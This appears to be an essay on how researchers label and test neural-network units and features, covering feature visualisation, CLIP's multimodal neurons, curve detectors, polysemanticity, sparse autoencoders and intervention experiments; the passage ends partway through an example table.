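The researchers devised a different check for networks that nobody has tampered with. They made feature visualisations for the last-layer units of ordinary InceptionV1, where they knew what each unit was supposed to respond to, such as cats for the cat unit. They put each visualisation back through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those that photographs of the same category produced. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories.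 The score stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

The synthetic cat and the photographed cat both activate the cat unit, but mostly through different activations in earlier layers. The synthetic image is therefore a poor guide to how the network computes the "cat" score for a photograph of a cat, though it may still be good evidence of what activates the unit most. The check covered only last-layer units and one visualisation method, so pictures of units in middle layers might be better or worse guides.

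### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no way of reading such pictures can be reliable for every network. Suppose someone knows the images that activate a unit most and least, and both activations. They could ignore the images and guess that every other image produces an activation halfway between the two, and they would never be wrong by more than half the range. No method of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same two images and activations for which the method is wrong by at least half the range. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

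The images that activate a unit least and most don't show how it responds to images in between. Suppose two units each take a single pixel as input, and both have their lowest activation, 0, for black and their highest, 1, for white. The first stays near 0 until the pixel is almost white, then rises sharply. The second rises sharply as soon as the pixel is lighter than black, then stays near 1. A mid-grey pixel gives almost 0 in the first unit and almost 1 in the second.

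The result holds for neural networks in general, including those trained to minimise their error on a dataset. It also holds for functions that only increase, like the two in the example. The guarantee is possible only under very strong assumptions, such as the function being a straight line with one input.

This theorem is about guarantees, and it doesn't show that pictures are useless in practice. Borowski's participants did much better than guessing because they assumed that a unit that responds strongly to striped fur in one picture will respond to it in another, which is often true. But the maximum itself doesn't justify this assumption, and it seems to have failed just below the peak, where scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. A picture can therefore suggest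 a unit's label, but other evidence has to support it.

### The "Middle East" unit

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) named units by hand in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Some of the names are far more abstract than "curve" or "dog head". The paper describes units for Spider-Man and Lady Gaga, though the great majority of people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, lists unit 1895 as a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism.

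Goh and colleagues used several kinds of picture to choose such names. They looked at the photographs that activated a unit and developed "faceted" feature visualisation, which steers the synthetic image towards one kind of content, such as faces or lettering. They also tested units on images of written words. For some units, including those for geographical regions, Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to plot how likely each kind of content was at different levels of activation. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that the region units also responded to the matching part of an unlabelled world map.

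The map supports a geographical name better than the rest of this evidence does. It contains no deserts, mosques or gunmen, so a unit that responds to the right part of it can't be responding only to the usual contents of news photographs. The hand-labelled plots also help, because they include activations below the peak. Cammarata found that what a unit responds to sometimes changes abruptly between medium and strong activations, which wouldn't be visible in a gallery of the pictures that activate it most. But the plots don't show how many pictures of the Middle East leave the unit inactive, which was the problem with AlexNet's Monarch unit.

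None of this explains why the neuron is named after the region, with terrorism only an "association". OpenAI's next example, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, is named after the topic instead. Someone could have called it a Latin America neuron associated with immigration. The Decoder mentions a "terror" neuron that responds to the Middle East, which may be a different unit or the same one with its name and association swapped.

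OpenAI describes the unit's link with terrorism as a bias CLIP inherited from its training data. On that description, the unit represents the Middle East and its response to terrorism is a kind of mistake. But if the captions in the training data often mention the Middle East and terrorism together, the unit might represent the topics people write about in connection with the region. Its response to terrorism would then accurately reflect prejudiced or lopsided writing. The harm to people from the region could be the same under either interpretation.

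Testing the unit on photographs could rule out some of its possible names. If it responds to a wedding in Amman but not to the aftermath of a bombing in Oslo, "Middle East" is a much better name than "terrorism". If it responds to both, either name alone leaves out half of what an auditor needs to know. Researchers could also change the unit's activation and observe the effect. OpenAI reports that CLIP's finance unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and that forcing it to fire can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. Forcing the Middle East unit to fire on a photograph of an empty street would show whether CLIP gives higher scores to captions about the region, about violence, or about both.

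## Units that respond to several unrelated things

If CLIP's Middle East unit responds to both a wedding in Amman and a bombing in Oslo, it has no single correct name. So when two people disagree about a unit's label, the evidence may not show which of two things the unit responds to, or the unit may respond to both.

### Either or both

To find out which of two things a unit responds to, a researcher needs inputs that contain one without the other. In the invented example of boats and water, the unit fired on most pictures of empty seas but on hardly any of boats on trailers. If it had fired on both kinds of picture, it would have responded to boats and water separately, and if it had fired on neither, it would have needed both at once.

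Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, contains the usual example, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, so ordinary pictures are enough to show that the unit responds to each without the other.

They don't show that the two things are unrelated, and Cammarata's newer label, V-shaped contours, implies that they are related. The table shows what three labels predict.

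| Picture | "Cat faces" | "Cat faces and car fronts" | "V-shaped contours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with pointed ears | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Car front with V-shaped lines | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |
| V-shaped flame | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| Cat with folded ears and no V-shaped contour | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |

V-shaped flames activate the unit, which counts against the explanation "cat faces and car fronts". But someone who believes the unit is polysemantic can add flames to the list, along with anything else that activates the unit. The cat with folded ears is a better test, because no addition to the list can explain why a cat face doesn't activate the unit. The same kind of test would help with Rudin's unit for dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

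### Giving one unit several labels

Most labelling software gives each unit a single label, so it can't report that a unit is polysemantic. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, describe a method that gives each unit in a language model five:

1. It collects 1,000 passages of text from the top 1% of the unit's activations, spread across that range.
2. It sorts the passages into five groups by meaning.
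3. A language model reads the 20 most strongly activating passages in each group and describes what they share.

If the five descriptions are similar, the unit probably has one meaning. If they differ widely, PRISM rates the unit as polysemantic. OpenAI researchers had marked one unit in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

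Kopf and colleagues tested each label by having a language model write new texts about the concept, then comparing how strongly the unit activated on these and on control texts. The score is the share of pairs in which the text about the concept activates the unit more than the control text does, so chance is 0.5. On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels that their method, PRISM, gives each unit scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives each unit one label.

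That comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. When Kopf and colleagues gave units labels that belonged to other units, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average over all five of the units' own labels was also 0.65, hardly better than the earlier method. PRISM therefore seems to find at least one good label for many units, but its results don't show that a typical unit responds to all five things its labels describe.

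PRISM can also describe one unfamiliar property as several familiar ones. It groups passages by meaning, so a unit that responded to a grammatical pattern could get five unrelated topics as labels. People may also agree that a unit is polysemantic without agreeing on its meanings. In a small check, one researcher labelled the same groups of passages without seeing PRISM's labels. For one unit, both sets of labels were very mixed, but the researcher's included "separation" and "encryption" where PRISM's included "recollection" and "personal experiences".

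### More features than units

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the layer represents. The layer doesn't give each feature its own unit but a direction, which is a particular mixture of activations across units. Two units can store three features like this:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
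|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to cats and cars, and unit 2 to cars and horses, so both are polysemantic. Later layers can still tell the three animals and vehicles apart. To detect cars, they can calculate

car score = 0.7 × unit 1 + 0.7 × unit 2

which gives 0.98 for a car and 0.7 for a cat or a horse. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out the cars. The same threshold on unit 1 alone picks out cats, and on unit 2 alone, horses.

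The scheme fails if a cat and a horse appear together. If their activations add, both units output 1, the car score is 1.4, and later layers detect a car that isn't there. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. A layer with two units can represent two features with one unit each, but training might still spread both features over both units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that individual units may be polysemantic even in a network with random weights.

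Many researchers conclude that they should interpret directions rather than units. In the example, each unit has two meanings, while the cat, car and horse directions have one each. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested this idea on a 256-unit early layer of a ResNet-50. They grouped the layer's activations into 256 clusters and took one direction from each. The five photographs that most activated a direction generally looked more alike than the five that most activated a unit, according to software that measures visual similarity.

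The advantage was largest for colour similarity and smaller for object category, so it may matter less for labels like "dog head". The advantage also doesn't apply to every direction. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found far fewer recognisable concepts when they replaced units with random mixtures of them. Researchers therefore have to search for the directions that are easier to interpret than units.

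### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A layer has a fixed number of units but infinitely many directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a finite list of directions from the layer's activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of the layer's activations for one input. The first step turns it into f, a usually much longer list with one number for each component of the autoencoder. The function σ makes sure that none of these numbers is negative and most are zero. The second step tries to rebuild x from f, and the result is x̂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one component. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

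L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty that grows when more components are active or when they are more strongly active, and λ sets its weight. A common choice for S is the sum of the numbers in f. A newer design called TopK keeps only the k largest numbers for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.

After training, researchers label each component as they would label a unit, so all the difficulties of labelling units apply to components too.

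The penalty can also favour a false description. Suppose an autoencoder has found the cat, car and horse directions, and a picture of a cat beside a horse gives activations of 1 and 1. The autoencoder can rebuild these activations exactly from "cat" and "horse" at strength 1 each, or from "car" alone at strength 1.43. With λ = 0.1 and the sum of the strengths as the penalty, the loss is 0.2 for the true description and 0.143 for the false one.

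### Different autoencoders, different components

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether repeated training finds the same components. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. The autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights.

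They then paired the components of the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once comparing the weights that detect each component and once comparing the weights that rebuild activations from it. They counted a component as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On this scale, 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

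Only 42% of the 32,768 components were shared between runs. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 components trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the components in a given run appeared in no other run.

Some of these unshared components looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which passages activated the component. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might not have found the first component.

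Autoencoders that use the sum as a penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Overlap rose with longer training but fell with more components. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of a different design, had found that more than 90% of components were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) likewise reported that its training runs were robust to two seeds.

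Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different sizes, with between 768 and 98,304 components, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no part divides into smaller ones).

One way to test whether an autoencoder is complete is to add components from a larger one. If a component improves the reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder was missing something. In one comparison, an autoencoder with 1,536 components had 657 with no close match in one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such components to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstruction, so it was incomplete.

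Larger autoencoders can fill some of the gaps, but they can also combine simpler features into single components. Leask and colleagues imagine pictures of shapes in three colours and three forms. A small autoencoder could use six components, such as "blue" and "square", with two active for each picture. A larger one could use nine, such as "blue square", with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution because fewer components are active.

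They looked for such combinations by training another sparse autoencoder on the directions of the one with 49,152 components. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 components. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a component's parts picked that component out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

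The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts were far from a full replacement. The breakdown also does not show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from those parts. The network might use a single feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those of related ideas. Leask and colleagues make a strong case that autoencoders of different sizes give different lists of parts, but a weaker case that the parts in their second list are more basic.

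### What users of the method reply

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can answer that they don't need a canonical list of features. Leask and colleagues call the choice of autoencoder size subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard the components as a practical way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

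This answer is reasonable for someone who wants to find a direction that changes a model's behaviour in a useful way. It also weakens the claim that different lists must be rival interpretations, since a model can have a direction for blue squares as well as separate directions for blue and for square. But it doesn't help someone who wants to infer that a model lacks a feature because a list omits it. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features could help establish that "a model will never lie". If a third of the components appear in only one run out of nine, finding no component for lying in one list is weak evidence that the model will never lie.

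Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that, across several models and types of autoencoder, stable components carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the model's output. Removing one unstable component generally makes little difference, and most unstable components respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

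In a simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders could recover the right group of directions even when different runs chose different axes within it. Similarly, we can describe a position on the same map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west.

If this explains most of the instability in real models, the network's structure is more definite than the lists suggest, but labels for the unstable components still depend partly on the random seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws a similar distinction, concluding that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. A small average effect would not reassure an auditor looking for behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers.

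### Good scores from random networks

A component can have a convincing label even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model write labels for 100 components from each autoencoder. The language model then read passages with certain words marked, and used the label to judge whether those words had activated the component.

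Trained and random models had similar scores in many settings. The scores overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smaller ones. Labels did poorly when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers for every word. Three of the components they show from this control scored 0.503, 0.497 and 0.464, where guessing gives 0.5. So the test can detect labels that fit nothing, but it doesn't show whether a label that fits describes something the network learned.

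This is partly because components in the random models tended to respond to a single word or piece of a word, such as "papers" or "small", which makes them easy to label. Some labels were still misleading. The label for one component described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but its three strongest examples all contained "Stark" (Starkville, "Stark Raving Solutions" and Tony Stark).

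In trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some still had high-scoring labels. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure of language, which an autoencoder could describe correctly. They advise running the same method on a random network before attributing a component to training.

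Components don't necessarily get better labels than units, either. Kopf and colleagues found that the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 and 0.71 for units in two language models, but only 0.57 and 0.54 for autoencoder components in two others. Because the models differ, the scores aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that components are easier to describe.

### The case for single units

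A network whose units each represented one thing would not need an autoencoder. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that under certain conditions the best classifier has exactly such units. They suppose that each input comes from a set of underlying factors, such as the size and colour of an object, and assume the following:

- A category comes first and determines how likely each factor is to be strong. Given the category, the factors are independent, never negative, and follow exponential distributions, so they are often weak and occasionally strong.
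- The categories are equally common, outnumber the factors, and leave the same amount of uncertainty about them.
- The input preserves all the information about the factors.
- The layer has exactly as many units as there are factors.
- Activations can't be negative, and their variance within each category is fixed.
- Training finds the best possible classifier and, among equally good ones, the one with the lowest energy, meaning the smallest average squared activations.

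As a result, each unit's activation equals one factor times a positive constant. To see why energy and non-negativity matter, take two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The average square of an activation is its variance plus the square of its mean.

| Unit | Variance | Mean | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

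Adding the factors uses more energy than using one of them. Subtracting them would use less energy than either, but the activation would sometimes be negative, which would violate the assumptions.

In simulations with ten random seeds, units lined up with single factors when the factors were sparse and the activations non-negative, but only after long training. Moderate violations of some assumptions did little harm to this alignment, but allowing negative factors was much more harmful.

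The hardest assumption to accept for a real network is that the layer has exactly as many units as there are factors, since superposition is supposed to arise when features outnumber units. Nobody knows how many factors photographs have. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap is whether a true set of sparse factors exists at all, which they call "perhaps a philosophical question". If no such set exists, their theorem can't be used to decide which labels are right.

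The same paper also gives sparse autoencoders some theoretical support. When a layer compresses many factors into fewer units, someone who knows the directions can recover the factors if few are active at once and different combinations never produce the same activations. The cat, car and horse example meets this condition if each picture shows only one of them, but not if a cat and a horse can appear together. An autoencoder must also learn the directions, which is harder. In the simulations, a related method that also learned them recovered factors with a correlation of about 0.86 when one was active at a time, and did worse when more were active.

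Evidence from trained networks is more modest. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) searched TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, for units that respond to only one concept. They gave it records of emergency patients and four tasks, such as predicting who would need intensive care. Their concepts were diagnostic codes, such as those for transport accidents.

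For each unit and code, p is the share of all 2,304 units that carried at least as much information about the code as that unit. −log p is high if the unit stands out for that code. A unit's selectivity for a code is its −log p for that code divided by the sum of its −log p values for all the codes, so a unit that stood out for one code and no other would score 1.

Most units weren't selective. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit in the last layer matched with the code for congenital malformations. The best matches were statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, and Knauer and Rodner report finding no unit that responds almost exclusively to one concept. The 0.73 also depends on the list of codes, because shorter lists tend to give higher values. The search measures only how well a unit's activation matches a code, so it can't show whether TabPFN uses the last-layer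 unit as a sign of congenital malformations or of something that often accompanies them, such as earlier stays in intensive care.

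## Tests that can tell rival interpretations apart

Researchers can use four kinds of test to check whether TabPFN's unit responds to congenital malformations or to something that accompanies them, which more patient records of the same kind won't show. Each kind of test can mislead them in a different way.

| Test | What it can rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the unit's activation on new inputs for which the rival labels disagree | Labels that fitted only because two things occurred together in the old inputs | The new inputs may differ in ways nobody intended |
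| Change the unit's activation and observe the output | Claims that the network relies on the unit for a certain task | Other units may make up for the change, or the change may create a state that no real input produces |
| Build a replacement for the unit from its interpretation | Accounts too vague or incomplete to do the job | A different mechanism may produce the same activations |
| Look for the same unit in other networks | Accidents of a single training run | Networks trained on similar pictures share the same correlations |

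### Inputs on which the labels disagree

An input helps to choose between two labels only if they predict different activations for it. Take the invented unit that might detect boats or open water. Suppose that, allowing for some errors, a water unit would fire on 90% of pictures of an empty sea and a boat unit on 5%. Each such picture that makes the unit fire then multiplies the odds in favour of "water" by

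0.90 / 0.05 = 18

Three pictures that each favour the same label by 18 to 1 multiply the odds by 18³, or 5,832, if the errors are independent. For a picture of a boat on open water, both labels predict that the unit will fire 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1, so even ten thousand such pictures would leave the odds unchanged.

The calculation compares only labels that somebody has thought of. The pictures of empty seas support "blue textured area" about as much as they support "water". The new pictures may also differ from the old ones in ways the researcher didn't intend. For example, a unit shown a boat pasted onto a photograph of a lawn might respond to the hard edges of the cut-out. Researchers can defend almost any label afterwards by adding exceptions, so they should write down its predictions before running the pictures through the network.

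*Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who works on medical imaging, proposes a test for interpretability tools. Some researchers would explain a network with the help of a tool and others without it, to see whose explanations better predict the network's responses to new inputs. The post suggests using ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and predicting failures, such as a stop sign that the network will miss when it is upside down.

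### Ten curve detectors

The fullest study of this kind is by Cammarata, Olah and others at OpenAI, who claimed in 2020 that each of ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 detects curves at a particular orientation. They chose curves partly to persuade sceptics, since few people doubt that networks contain edge detectors and curves are only slightly more complicated. Curves are also easy to draw in whatever number an experiment needs. The researchers expected the study to take a week, but it took months.

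The researchers examined unit 379 most closely. Many of the pictures that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so "clock" was a serious rival to "curve". They therefore sampled pictures from the unit's whole range and found a gradation that the label "clock" does not predict. The strongest activations came from clear curves at one orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines tended to leave the unit's total near zero. The most negative totals, which the ReLU turns into zero, came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

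The unit's total, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum of activations in layer 3a, so each weighted activation is the exact contribution of one unit in that layer at one position. These contributions can be used to find which part of a picture was responsible for the unit's response. In the clock pictures, they indicated that it was the curves.

Without seeing the activations, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing orientation and unrelated pictures. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation, but many pictures he had marked as unrelated also activated the unit. When the researchers looked at the contributions from layer 3a, they found faint curves in many of these pictures and suggested that the unit detects some curves better than people do. That may be true, since Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he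 was seeing afterimages. But this explanation weakens the test, because hardly any picture can count against the label if the labeller is assumed to have missed a curve whenever none is visible.

Strong activations were so rare that most of the pictures labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers thought that labelling errors would dominate any estimate of recall, so they weighted each level of activation by how often it occurred. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation. The researchers attributed the other 45%, a large share, to labelling errors and to noisy pictures that made the unit misfire.

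Artificial pictures avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter knows what they contain. The researchers drew curves of many radii and orientations, and some raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. A unit that responds to any edge with the right slope would also respond to many curves, so the researchers drew angles too. The angles activated the units, mainly when one side lined up with the curve that activates the unit most, but the activation grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

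In a test of orientation, each unit's activation rose and fell around its preferred angle as photographs were rotated, and as one unit's activation faded, another's increased. The table shows what each kind of evidence contributes.

| Evidence | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the whole range of activations | A detector for clocks only | Round objects in general, or something that accompanies curves |
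| Contributions from layer 3a | A response to the background or to the numbers on the clock | Round objects in general |
| Rotated photographs | Round objects, whose outlines contain every orientation | Any shape with an edge at the right angle |
| Drawn curves | Particular objects, colours and textures | Edges and angles |
| Drawn angles | Edges and angles as such | A curve, or a curve with short lines across it |

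The last entry refers to an effect that the researchers call combing, in which short lines at right angles to a curve make the units respond more strongly. Nobody knows why. The lines may help the network recognise real curves, since wheels have spokes and clock faces have markings. The units might also help to detect fur, or combing might be a by-product of how the network builds them. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's radius or orientation could change the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" is a good summary but fails for some pictures.

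### Writing the detector by hand

A unit can respond to curves for reasons its label doesn't describe. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the weights leading into curve detectors to find out how they work. Rohin Shah of DeepMind explains in his Alignment Newsletter that filters for stripes feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape that the next unit detects. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but many of its units are rotated copies of one another, which Shah says reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

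Olah then wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, without looking at the learned weights. According to *Curve Circuits*, the hand-written curve detectors approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. But they were less robust, and Shah notes that they could not handle colours and textures as the originals could.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls writing the weights by hand a very high standard for understanding a system. This standard excludes vague explanations, which are common, because nobody can turn them into working weights. Matching activations alone would not prove much, for the reason Rudin gives against surrogates. But the researchers had also traced the learned weights, which are evidence that the network itself builds curves out of lines.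 The known failures with colour and texture also help, because they show where the explanation stops working.

The ten units don't cover every curve orientation. The researchers explained the gaps partly by units that respond to curves at two orientations. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found more curve detectors that fill in gaps. These detectors were spread over several units, some of which had seemed uninterpretable. So the curve label still fits the ten units, but a list of single units leaves out part of what the layer represents.

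The next layer has an example that supports Rudin better. Unit 406 of layer 4a looked like a detector for upward curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, and the researchers decided that a tilted circle in three dimensions was a better description. They called this unit a good example of how interpretation can be subjective. In their view, the layer lies between those that detect abstract shapes and those that detect objects in the world, so someone has to judge which vocabulary to use. That is a much smaller concession than saying that all labels are subjective, because "upward curve" does not fit the responses at the two other angles, whoever judges it.

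### Testing written descriptions of language-model units

Researchers have spent months on only a few units. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL as part of the project by Bills and colleagues. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that GPT-4 itself had scored at 0.8 or higher, the top 0.6%.

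In one study, researchers treated each description as a claim that the unit fires on all the text that fits it and on nothing else. To look for missing activations, they had another language model write sentences containing 20 words or phrases that fitted the description. To look for unexpected activations, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the unit and had the model decide whether these fitted the description.

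On average, the units fired on 64% of the text that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that made them fire matched those descriptions. A unit described as responding to days of the week fired at "Wednesday" but not at "Thursday", and one described as responding to four-digit years fired at "1959" but not at "2003". The F1-score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random units. So the descriptions bore some relation to their units but were often wrong.

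Among these 300 descriptions, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the F1-score was −0.1, so GPT-4's scores didn't show which descriptions were best. Huang and colleagues also blame the samples selected for scoring. If a unit fires only at "2000" but is described as firing at "2000" and "2001", hardly any sample will contain "2001", so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

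Huang and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the units as described. They ran the network on one input while replacing part of its internal state with values from another, which is called an interchange intervention. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain units carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Because many units had similar descriptions, they replaced the activations of whole groups of units for numbers, verbs, times and places. They compared the units whose descriptions best matched a concept against random units, and against units whose activations correlated best with the concept in the test sentences.

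On most tasks, units chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Units with number descriptions had somewhat more effect. Units chosen by correlation had much more effect than either, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. Using the descriptions to decide which part of the network to edit might therefore work no better than picking units at random.

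These results are stronger evidence against the descriptions than against interpreting units at all. The correlation method, which had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves, showed that some units that closely track a concept do affect the answer. But these effects involved hundreds of units, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single unit altered the model's behaviour in the predicted way. A failed intervention can also mean that the researchers picked the wrong task, since a unit might detect numbers in dates but play no part in converting miles to kilometres.

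Some of the descriptions were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the full collection contained the phrase "related to". If a description mentions "pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether a unit that fires at "lasagne" confirms or contradicts it. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. It would then be clear whether lasagne was included, although fewer people could read the explanation.

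### Does a clear label mean an important unit?

A correct label doesn't show that a network needs the unit. Many studies of this question measure class selectivity, which is high if a unit responds much more to one category than to the rest. A common index is

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on the category it responds to most and r is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 8 on Labradors and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

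*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews the ablation studies. Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time and also used other measures. They found that networks with more selective units did no better on new pictures, and sometimes did worse, and that selective units seemed no more important than confusing ones. Researchers also removed a language model's "sentiment neuron", a unit known for distinguishing positive from negative reviews, and the network detected sentiment almost as well without it.

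Zhou and colleagues reported in 2018 that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but that it helps predict the damage to particular categories. Olah and his co-workers found an example in InceptionV1. When they removed a unit that responds to right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

Networks may also have spare units. If either of two units is enough to detect snow, removing one will make no difference, but removing both will. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues when they removed units one at a time, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed several together. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

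Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. They therefore changed how networks learn. In outline, training minimised

classification error − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Meta AI (2020) reports that reducing selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, whereas increasing selectivity did significant harm. Networks with less selectivity coped better with blurred and noisy pictures but were easier to fool with deliberately altered ones. Meta AI compares selective units to a car's exhaust, which varies with the car's speed but doesn't propel it, and concludes that researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat units if networks can recognise cats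 without them.

The training experiments show that a network can classify well without highly selective units, so it would be a mistake to assume that every good classifier must contain them. But the experiments don't show whether or how an ordinary network uses the selective units it has.

The experiments also provide little evidence about curve detectors. Curves appear in wheels, cups and faces, so a curve detector could average 3 on bicycles and 2 on other categories, for a selectivity of only 0.2, even if its label is accurate. A unit can be easy to interpret without being selective for any category in the training data.

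Leavitt and Morcos's more lasting contribution is probably their advice on how to state claims about units. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is unfalsifiable, because nobody has said what would count against it. Their improved version predicts that removing units selective for curves will reduce accuracy on pictures of round things, in proportion to how selective the units are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves across many units. If so, removing the right mixture of activations should reduce accuracy more than removing single units. They warn that without measurements, researchers looking at pictures of units can see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. This is close to Rudin's objection, but Leavitt and Morcos respond by asking for better experiments.

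### An effect that the experimenter creates

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an interchange intervention can also succeed on a part of a network that plays no role in the behaviour. Suppose a layer has three units, P, Q and R, and the next layer calculates a cat score of 2Q + R. Q is always zero on real pictures, and no later part of the network uses P.

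| Picture | P | Q | R | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, with P from the cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
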